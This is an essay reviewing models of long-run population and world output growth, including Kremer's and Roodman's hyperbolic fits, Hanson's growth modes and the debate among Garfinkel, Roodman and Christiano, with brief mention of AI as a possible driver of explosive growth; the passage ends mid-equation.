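Long before t0, the constant τ has almost no effect on the curve, so growth is still hyperbolic. At t0 population reaches its maximum, C/τ, and then declines. With τ at 32 years, the peak is 8.23 billion in 2030. The curve is nearly symmetrical around that date, so population falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, about the same as in 1998.

The October 2026 figure of 8.3 billion is already above this peak of 8.23 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank counts, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but with about 70 million people added each year, they would also have passed the peak around the end of 2025. The 1% error in the total matters less than the error in the growth rate. The new formula gives growth of about 0.3% a year for late 2026, a third of the actual rate. For population to peak in 2030, growth would have to stop within four years.

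Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, illustrate how little a good fit to past data helps in predicting the future. In their equation the growth rate is proportional to e^(K·N), where N is population and K is a constant. The equation can fit different historical periods closely, but only if K changes from positive to negative around 1970. With the earlier value, population could become infinite as early as 2053. With the later one, it reaches about 74 billion in 2260. If they also assume that the Earth can support only 2 billion people, population halves by 2064. The equation can't be used to predict when K will change.

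### Projections from births and deaths

UN demographers instead start with the number of people of each age and sex in every country, then apply expected rates of birth, death and migration. Their 2024 projection puts the population peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, more than 50 years later and about 2 billion higher than Yakovenko's formula gives.

Much of the difference comes from the population's age structure. Yakovenko cites a news report that global fertility may already have fallen below the level that keeps population constant, which is slightly more than two children per woman. But a population with many young people can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below that level, because the number of women of childbearing age is still rising. Yakovenko's formula does not account for age, and the early population decline it predicts follows from the choice of equation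 rather than from data on births.

The UN's date is uncertain too. From 2017 to 2022 the UN lowered its forecasts and moved the expected peak earlier, and Yakovenko expects further changes in that direction. In 1997, Discover reported on a study in which other demographers forecast a similar total. They expected population, then 5.8 billion, to reach perhaps 10.6 billion within 80 years and probably never to double again. These forecasts depend on assumptions about future birth rates. Demographers can check those assumptions against new births every year, long before an error has a large effect on the total.

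## The case that world output grows faster than exponentially

World population stopped following the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 within a few decades, but economists have since found a better explanation for that kind of curve and applied it to output. They attribute the accelerating growth to inventions, rather than to the coalitions between people that von Foerster and colleagues proposed. If a larger economy invents more, and inventions make it larger still, its growth rate should rise with its size.

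### The ideas feedback loop

The argument has four premises:

- Any number of people can use an idea at the same time.
- More people produce more ideas.
- More ideas raise output.
- More output feeds more people.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) describes an ideas feedback loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas.

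Economists call the property in the first premise non-rivalry. If one factory is using a machine, another can't use it, but both can use the same design. A country that doubles its workers and factories can therefore double its output without any new ideas. If it also has better ideas, output more than doubles.

In Roodman's numerical example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. The inputs triple, so output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed the same, output would have doubled in each generation, which is ordinary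 exponential growth.

The premise about food and people comes from Thomas Malthus and applies to societies where food limits population. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested it by comparing countries before industrialisation. Those with better technology and more productive land had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes.

### From the premises to a hyperbola

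Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned these premises into a short mathematical model. Output Y depends on technology A and population p, while the amount of land is fixed:

Y = A · p^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is A / p^(1−α), which falls as more people share the land. Population grows until output per person is back at a subsistence level m:

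A / p^(1−α) = m

Because m is constant, A and p^(1−α) must grow at the same rate. The growth rate of population is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α. If α is 2/3, technology that is 1% better can support 3% more people.

The model also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population:

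growth rate of A = c · p

where c measures how inventive each person is. Combining the two results gives

growth rate of p = (c / (1 − α)) · p

This is the general growth equation with B equal to 1 and s equal to c / (1 − α), so its solution is a hyperbola:

p = 1 / (1/p0 − s·t)

Output is m times population, so it follows the same curve.

The result still holds if each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, so that the same number of inventors improves an advanced technology by a smaller percentage. The growth rate of A is then c·p / A, and since A is proportional to p^(1−α), the population growth rate is proportional to p^α. If α is 2/3, B falls from 1 to 2/3, and the curve still reaches infinity in finite time.

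The assumption that population adjusts immediately to better technology matters more. In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to adjust, so incomes slowly rise. If people have fewer children as they get richer, population growth eventually falls and the model never reaches a singularity.

### Population size and population growth

To test the simple model, Kremer compared population with its later growth rate in 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The slope is close to the 0.56 points per billion implied by the 1960 formula, as expected, since both describe much the same history.

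Other population estimates gave similar slopes. The acceleration began long before modern industry. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600.

But the slope, s, was far from constant. The solution for p can be rearranged to give s for any period from the population at its start and end. Kremer's figures give 2.4 percentage points per billion people from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, 0.25 from then to 1600, and 0.42 from 1600 to 1960. These differences don't show in the regression because recent centuries, with their large populations and high growth rates, largely determine the line. The growth rate rose with population over the long run, but the evidence that it rose in direct proportion is much weaker.

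A regression of this kind also can't show that population caused the acceleration. Kremer found that some exponential functions of the date could explain growth rates on their own, although he doubted that any obvious economic variable had followed such a path for so long.

### Regions cut off after the last ice age

Comparing separate regions avoids this problem, because the date is the same for all of them. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, which left five regions with almost no contact until about 1500. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones would have had more inventors. By 1500 they should have had better technology and more people per square kilometre.

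| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set s) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | |

In 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four regions still inhabited falling into this order would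 be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich later used a mathematical model of how people learn skills from one another to study Tasmania. He concluded that the island's roughly 4,000 inhabitants were too few to maintain complex skills (Henrich 2004, as described in Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes*).

These odds assume that nothing else about a region varied with its size. Davidson points out that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking even if population had no effect on invention. A larger landmass is likely to have more such species.

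The model fits the densities less well than the ranking. It predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density, and it needs a value of s more than six times as high as the regression's. The comparison supports the claim that larger populations developed technology faster, and Davidson counts it as real evidence for the feedback loop. But it covers only five regions, so it is weak evidence about how strong the feedback was.

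### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman wrote the most detailed statistical version of the argument in June 2020 and posted it on arXiv in May 2026. He takes what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of past cases instead of the details of the present one. An inside view of this century is that population growth will fade, poor countries will finish catching up, and world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. An outside view starts from how the growth rate has changed before. Davidson notes that the rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades.

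The preferred series has 36 figures for world output between 10,000 BCE and 2019, each an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of output per person. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had no direct estimate of output per person and assumed that it moved with population. The early part of the series is therefore mostly a record of population. Because that record is rough, he gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of the newest.

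An ordinary growth equation produces one smooth path from each starting point, but plagues, wars and lucky inventions have pushed output off any such path, sometimes with effects that lasted for centuries. Roodman therefore used a stochastic differential equation, which adds a random shock at every moment:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term in brackets is the general growth equation. The second, with δ usually negative, stands for depreciation, such as worn-out machines and forgotten skills. In the last term, dW is a tiny step of a random walk, and σ sets the size of the random shocks.

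The stochastic model also suits data with very uneven gaps. The first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. An ordinary regression assigns one random error to each gap, although the shocks within a long gap would have affected all the growth that followed them. The stochastic model lets those shocks accumulate. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories with a known B, the stochastic model's estimates varied less than half as much as the regression's.

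The equation can be solved with Y^(−B), the quantity used earlier to find the singularity. With shocks, this quantity fluctuates as it falls toward zero, so output becomes infinite thousands of years earlier in some simulated histories than in others, and in some it may never do so. Roodman hoped that including shocks would make infinite output possible but not certain.

### Explosion in 2047

A statistical test firmly rejects constant exponential growth in world output over the whole period. The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations that start from 2019 output, half of the paths reach infinity by 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The probability that output never reaches infinity in the model is about 10^−69.

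Different data change the date by decades but still lead to an explosion.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
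| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |

Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because that is well after the development of language, which changed how ideas spread. He prefers one figure per decade because yearly data mix short-term ups and downs with long-run growth. Both choices are reasonable, but using yearly data would move the date of the explosion back by 26 years. Errors in the ancient figures matter less, because raising or lowering them all by the full margin of uncertainty moves the date by three or four years.

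The estimated exponent for population, near 0.55, is about half of what Kremer found using a different method, which gave values from 0.9 to 1.4. The lower value is easier to reconcile with the fall in s between ancient and modern times. In an earlier study, Johansen and Sornette estimated a common singularity for population and output in 2052, give or take ten years.

The figure of 10^−69 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows largely from the form of the equation. With B above 0 and all the constants fixed, growth can't level off. Output can avoid exploding only by shrinking until depreciation outweighs growth, which on the preferred estimates happens below roughly $69 million a year, about a millionth of world output in 2019. The figure is the probability of such a collapse and has no bearing on whether growth might stay at 3%.

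### The fitted curve and actual growth

For a hyperbola without shocks, the time left until the singularity is 1 / (B·g), where g is the growth rate. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3% a year, that is 61 years. Even at 3.5%, the average for 2010 to 2019, it is 52 years, which would put the singularity in about 2071. The median date of 2047 is only 28 years after 2019. For the formula to give that date, growth would have to be 6.5% a year.

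With Roodman's estimates of s and B, the fitted equation implies a growth rate of about 7% at the 2019 level of output, twice the actual rate. The next table compares the implied and actual rates for earlier periods. The implied rates leave out the random shocks and use the level of output halfway through each period on a logarithmic scale.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by the fitted equation |
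|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| 1000–1700 | 0.17% | 0.28% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.47% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.63% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 1990–2019 | 3.4% | 5.4% |

The equation captures the rise in annual growth from hundredths of a percent to several percent, but it errs in the same direction for long periods. Actual growth was slower than the equation implies until 1700, faster from 1700 to 1970, and slower again after 1990.

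Roodman's own checks found the same problem. If the model were right, the actual figures would fall evenly across the range of its forecasts, with no link between one error and the next. The preferred version failed the test for independent errors. It passed the test for evenness, but perhaps only because it has so few data points.

He also fitted the model repeatedly, each time using only data from before a given date to forecast output at that date. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, even though the data used by then included the start of the Industrial Revolution. All four figures since 1990 were low in the range of forecasts. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history suggests.

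The model looks better when it starts in 10,000 BCE and runs forward. Actual output then stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is a weak test because those histories vary so much. Half of them explode by 1527, and others still have not by the year 5000.

The predicted date has also moved later as more data were included. The median explosion year was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019. If the growth rate holds steady, the predicted time remaining, 1 / (B·g), stays the same, so the date moves back by one year every year. To be on course for 2047, world output would have to be growing by almost 9% a year in 2026, but the IMF forecasts 3.1%.

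### What to make of an impossible forecast

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, and suggests three factors missing from the equation that could prevent it. New ideas take time to spread, whereas the equation treats their effects as instant. People may change how much they invest and consume when growth becomes very fast. And production uses up energy and natural resources.

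Slow spreading would keep output from becoming infinite, but output could still increase enormously. Resource limits could have a larger effect. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that renews slowly and shrinks as the economy uses it. Output still took off, but then the resources ran down and output fell to almost nothing. He therefore takes the fit as a sign of instability, which could end in a boom, a collapse or some mixture of the two. He thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible cause of a boom.

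Roodman also has a theoretical reason for taking the warning seriously. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, growth settles at a constant rate because the model assumes that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates. Roodman shows that if output also affects technology and population, the system almost never grows steadily and usually explodes or decays. Growth may still be steady, but that needs an explanation as much as acceleration does.

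This is a good reason not to assume that 3% growth will last forever, but it doesn't justify trusting the model's probabilities, which hold only if the equation is right. Roodman says in a note that his uncertainty ranges leave out doubt about the model's structure. Someone who is 99% sure of the equation, and thinks output will never explode if the equation is wrong, should put the chance of no explosion at about 1%, which is 10^67 times the model's figure. Even 99% confidence would be far too high, given the failed test and thirty years of growth below the forecasts.

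### Growth since 1900

Davidson blames the poor fit to recent growth on the argument's last premise, that higher output leads to a larger population. The demographic transition ended this link in developed countries around 1880. That broke the feedback loop, so growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Output per person in the richest economies has indeed grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900.

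On this view, the model applies only while more output leads to more people, so the recent data do not refute it. The explanation is plausible, and Kremer had already built falling birth rates into his fuller model. It fits the richest economies better than the world as a whole, where growth kept rising until the 1960s. But if more output no longer leads to more people, the equation can't be used to forecast this century, and the 2047 date is no longer meaningful.

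Davidson still thinks growth above 30% a year is plausible by 2100, though far from certain, because AI could take the place of people in the loop. If AI systems could do most production and research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) likewise argues that AI could bring back the increasing returns behind past acceleration. But the loop would restart when AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, and a curve fitted to twelve thousand years of world output can't show when that will be.

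## The case for a few step changes, and the quality of old data

Roodman's fitted curve underestimates growth between 1700 and 1970 and overestimates growth since 1990. Such errors would be unsurprising if the growth rate had stayed roughly constant for long periods and jumped a few times in between.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson built a model of this kind. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper revised in 2000, described two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials:

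Y = a1 · 2^(t/d1) + a2 · 2^(t/d2) + ...

Each term is a growth mode with its own starting size, a, and doubling time, d. A fast mode can begin so small that it hardly affects the total for thousands of years. Once it overtakes the slower modes, the whole economy grows at its rate.

Hanson fitted the formula to 54 estimates of world output and needed four terms for a good fit. Three of them match familiar stages of history: hunting and gathering, farming, and industry. The fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, seems only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. Hanson therefore tried another formula, which combines two modes x and y as

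(x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

If c is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger c makes the switch sharper, and a c close to 0 makes it more gradual. The best fit has a c of 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, and doesn't need the extra mode.

| Mode | Doubling time (sum of four) | Largest mode from | Doubling time (three combined) | Largest mode from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
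| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the sum has eight adjustable constants, while a simple hyperbola has only three. Hanson also fitted the models to data up to 1900 alone. The sum of four exponentials then forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in Hanson's data it grew 37-fold. This is impressive, although Hanson chose four terms by looking at the whole series, including the twentieth century.

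The three-mode version, which Hanson prefers, forecast only 22-fold growth. It has also done badly since 2000. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11% a year, and the formula gives industry and farming equal weight in 2020, so world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year. It grew by about 3%. Hanson's data include an allowance of about 0.7 percentage points a year for new and better goods, but adding that to the actual rate still leaves it below 4%.

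### Extrapolating to a next mode

Hanson then asked how fast a further mode might be. In the three-mode version, farming made growth about 240 times faster and industry about 150 times faster. Hanson took a third ratio from animal evolution. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and human hunting economies grew roughly 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* gives the next doubling time in days, but adds that the record only "weakly suggests" it.

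The three results are close together, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Only two of the ratios compare economies with each other, and one of those depends on a 6.3-year doubling time that the world economy has never reached. The sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, and its ratios imply a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years.

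The date of the next mode is even less certain. In the three-mode version, it would have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did. Comparison with the era of brain growth gives 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Two or three past cases are too few to show which count is right, or whether eras have a typical length.

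Regular steps would also lead to a singularity if they continued. Output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting era before growth sped up 240-fold, which is 7.9 doublings of the growth rate. In the farming era, output doubled 7.6 times before the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. In both eras, the ratio of growth-rate doublings to output doublings is equivalent to a B of about 0.9, so a hyperbola could pass close to the same averages. The two models differ mainly in how they describe growth within each era, where the evidence is weakest.

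Hanson suggests that a step happens when the economy reorganises around an activity that has long grown faster than the economy itself. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Computer hardware was growing even faster when Hanson wrote. But Hanson notes that almost all such activities slow down once the size of the economy limits them, so a fast-growing sector is poor evidence that a new mode is coming.

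### Where ancient population figures come from

Open Philanthropy mentions that China and Rome held censuses in ancient times, but most of the world had no population count until the nineteenth century or later. For earlier dates, researchers often estimate population by multiplying an area by the number of people they think each square kilometre could support. The ecologist Edward Deevey did this in 1960 for the period before farming. For 300,000 BCE, a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres gives a population of about 1 million.

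Hanson considered Deevey's figures outdated speculation and replaced them with two newer ones, but these have problems too. One, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, is half a million people for the period from 1 million to 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that the area and density in Weiss's paper multiply to 9.65 million. The other, about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE, comes from genetic evidence. Roodman points out that this measures the breeding population from which people today descend, which may have been much smaller than the number alive at the time.

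From 10,000 BCE onward, most long series rely on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how they arrived at their numbers. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they had almost nothing on which to base a figure for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but they still gave one. For Burma they cited a count of houses in 1783 and censuses starting in 1871, but their estimates go back to 400 BCE.

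Where they had no data for a country, they often assumed it grew at the same rate as a similar one. In the atlas, 35% of countries have the same growth rate between the years 1 and 1000, and Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. The atlas therefore contains far fewer separate pieces of evidence than estimates.

Some of these assumptions directly affect the shape of the world population curve. McEvedy and Jones defended their low figure for the year 1, about 100 million below the figure for 1000, by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected. Guinnane concludes that they wanted population to grow at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. A smooth curve in these data, or a test result showing constant growth before 1500, may therefore simply reflect the assumption used to produce the data.

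De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, says that most long-run population series are close together. Roodman finds that they rarely differ by more than 30%. But later authors copied and adjusted earlier figures, so the agreement between series is weak evidence that they are accurate.

De Long mentions one large exception, a 1986 estimate by Kenneth Blaxter for 5000 BCE that is about eight times as high as the others. Using his estimate instead of the others adds 0.04 percentage points a year to growth over the previous five thousand years and subtracts as much from growth over the next five thousand. By Kremer's figures, growth over the whole period averaged 0.037% a year. Growth after 5000 BCE could therefore have been faster or slower than before, depending on which estimate is right.

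Regional figures can be just as uncertain for much later dates. Guinnane reports that early twentieth-century estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico City before European contact ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million. Later research narrowed the range to between 1.2 and 6.1 million, still a fivefold difference.

### Estimates of ancient incomes

Output also depends on income per person, which nobody recorded for most of history. Economists usually assume it stayed near subsistence, as in Kremer's model. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world output per person at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500.

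Roodman's assumption that income moved with population between these dates fails for the best-known case, the Black Death. Incomes in Europe probably rose afterward because the survivors had more land each. As Roodman acknowledges, his series instead shows world income per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

De Long instead estimated early output per person from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each additional percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person, and De Long applied this relationship to earlier times. His estimates are $404 for the year 1, $494 for 1000 and $512 for 1500, so most of the increase comes before 1000, whereas Maddison's estimates put all of it after 1000. De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for new and better goods.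 This factor accounts for the 0.7 percentage points a year in Hanson's data and makes the modern jump larger. Roodman left it out because goods also improved before 1800, by an unknown amount.

What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls De Long's and Maddison's series the only serious attempts to estimate world output over the very long run. The two series rest on much the same sources, so Hanson's steps and Roodman's hyperbola are fitted to largely the same guesses. Hanson took output from De Long, who took population from Kremer, who relied on Deevey and on McEvedy and Jones. Roodman took early population from the same sources and incomes from Maddison, who also used McEvedy and Jones's atlas to fill gaps in his own population figures. Our World in Data (2026) still uses Maddison's work for the early part of its output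 series, which goes back to the year 1.

### Garfinkel's review

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) tested the hypothesis that the growth rate of the world economy rose roughly in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. This is Kremer's version of hyperbolic growth, with B equal to 1. The alternative was a single large change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

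Garfinkel argued that only data from before the Industrial Revolution can show whether growth sped up gradually as population rose or in a few steps. Suppose that population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year. A regression on the whole period would still find a positive B, because the growth rate was higher when population was larger. A positive B in data that include the Industrial Revolution therefore mainly confirms that growth sped up at some point.

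Garfinkel repeated the regression on the standard population estimates from 10,000 BCE onward, adding one date at a time. B was not clearly above 0 until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the range of uncertainty was about −0.2 to 0.5. Giving more weight to longer periods produced a B clearly above 0, but mostly because of one period, 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that period, B was not clearly above 0 until the data reached roughly the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel considered all of these results weak evidence, since Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

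Archaeologists also estimate past populations by radiocarbon dating charcoal, bones and other remains, and treating the number from each period as a rough guide to how many people lived then. They correct for older remains being more likely to have decayed. In many regions these estimates show a short burst of rapid growth, which archaeologists often link to the start of intensive farming, after which the population stays level or falls. Over the few thousand years around such a burst, average growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. If these estimates are right, the growth rate had not been rising steadily since the start of farming.

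Radiocarbon counts don't depend on McEvedy and Jones, but a change in how people lived can alter how much they left behind. Garfinkel relied on published graphs instead of analysing the counts statistically, and gave about a one in three chance that the counts provide almost no evidence on this question.

The review concluded that the data give very little support to a long hyperbolic trend, and that a one-off transition fits them at least as well. Garfinkel concluded more broadly that nobody knows much about growth before modern times. This counts against Roodman's precise dates more than against the idea that growth accelerated.

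### Replies from Roodman and Christiano

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1, because any positive value leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the point. In the regression up to 1700, the range for B excludes 1 but includes 0, and its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Those data are enough to reject Kremer's version, in which B is 1, but can hardly distinguish Roodman's from constant growth, in which B is 0.

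Roodman also argued that saying a curve fits means little unless the model states how errors should behave. Otherwise, one could draw the Manhattan skyline through the population data and blame every gap on error. Models usually require errors to be independent of one another. An S-curve that levels off in 1950, for example, would be too low in every later year, and such a run of errors would show that the curve has the wrong shape. Garfinkel, who had compared curves without a full model of this kind, agreed that this was a weakness. But he replied that the ancient data are so poor that a result deserves little trust if it depends on how one models the errors.

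This standard also counts against the hyperbola, since Roodman's own model failed its test for independent errors. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes. But he knew of no simple theory in which the present state of an economy determines when the next episode comes, whereas the ideas feedback loop explains how an economy's present state produces hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel pointed to existing two-sector models in which growth jumps once technology is good enough for industry to overtake farming.

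Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a different argument for smooth acceleration. He pointed out that a model with more adjustable constants will usually fit better even if it is wrong. Its initial probability is also divided among many more combinations of values, so each combination starts out less likely. Hanson's versions each have eight constants, not counting any for random shocks, while Roodman's has four, including one for shocks. By this reasoning, a model with steps has to fit considerably better than a smooth one before it becomes the more probable explanation.

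Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are unreliable, and showed how errors in them could affect the evidence for acceleration. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000. Nobody thinks it grew nearly that much, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the years 0 and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it by about 100 over the previous ten thousand years. Kremer's figures imply that it actually grew by a factor of about 40 in that time, and a higher population in the year 0 would raise that factor too. An error of a factor of two in one ancient population estimate could therefore remove the evidence for acceleration before 1500.

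Christiano's strongest evidence comes from after 1500, when the data are better and growth rose over several centuries, a pattern that three exponentials fit badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition spreading unevenly from country to country need not look like a sum of exponentials. The start of the period was also unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas let farmers in Europe and China feed many more people, which raised population growth without a general rise in the pace of invention.

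Garfinkel did not think that simplicity should settle the matter, because most prominent economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution as a break. In Robert Allen's account, trade raised wages in England, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and the machines led to further invention. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals, which limited how much an economy could produce. China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain but contributed few of the key inventions, which is hard to explain if population drives innovation.

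Christiano thought the place and exact date of industrialisation could be chance. In a model where random shocks shift history by five hundred years, China might have industrialised a few centuries after Europe. Garfinkel cited historians who saw no sign that China was on its way to industrialising, since by one estimate the industrial share of its economy halved between 1600 and 1840. Christiano also objected that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies does not explain why so many things changed together. Garfinkel admitted that the historians' explanations are never entirely satisfying. He leaned towards a break, but claimed only that a break was at least about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola.

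The available population totals cannot settle this argument. There is fairly good evidence against a close, steady link between population size and growth before 1500, but a weak link with large random shocks is much harder to rule out, because it can also produce long pauses and sudden bursts.

### What steps imply about the future

A step model doesn't make rapid future growth unlikely. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that Hanson's extrapolation and Roodman's both make a dramatic acceleration this century plausible, although the case is somewhat weaker if growth came in steps. Garfinkel reasons that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%. That estimate has no time limit, though, and the chance for any one century depends on how one counts.

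Hanson's three-mode version has two jumps in about 26 doublings of output, or one jump for every 13 doublings. At 3.1% growth, world output doubles between four and five times in a century, which gives roughly a 30% chance of a jump in that time. Counting by calendar time instead gives two jumps in about 12,000 years, or a chance of less than 2% per century. Christiano's approach supports counting by doublings, because people try more new things each year in a larger, faster-growing economy. This is reasonable, but two jumps are too few to test it.

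A newer kind of step model uses smaller and more frequent changes. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity, measured as output per unit of labour and capital combined, tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. That amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these increases, the percentage growth rate in such a model slowly falls. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found that additive growth fits better than exponential growth across countries and periods.

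According to The Roots of Progress, Philippon suggests that breaks occur at random, with a chance of about 0.5 to 1% each year. That implies a 39 to 63% chance of at least one in a century, but not how large it would be. A break like that of 1930 would be far smaller than the arrival of farming or industry. We therefore can't usefully predict the date of the next step from the past, but past growth shows that a long steady period can be followed by growth many times faster.

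## Why growth in the richest economies has not sped up

Growth in the richest economies has been steady since the late nineteenth century. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, though more slowly since the early 2000s. Over much of that time, the number of people looking for new ideas rose greatly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the research effort behind US growth rose more than twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2000s. In Kremer's simple model, where technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of possible inventors, growth should also have risen about twentyfold.

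### Jones's model of ideas and growth

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) explains why growth in the richest economies has not sped up. It assumes that each 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the one before. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory. Research produces growth within the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

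The model has two main equations:

y = A^σ · (1 − s)

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

Here y is output per person, A is the stock of ideas, R is the number of researchers and s is the share of people who do research. The exponent σ measures how much ideas raise output. A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and is unrelated to the B of the general growth equation.

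If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the term A^(−β) shrinks as technology improves, so the number of researchers has to rise to keep growth steady.

Suppose that A grows at a constant rate. Then R^λ · A^(−β) must also be constant, which means that growth in the number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

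λ · (growth rate of R) = β · (growth rate of A)

If researchers are a fixed share of a population that grows at a rate n, A grows at λ·n / β. Output per person grows σ times as fast:

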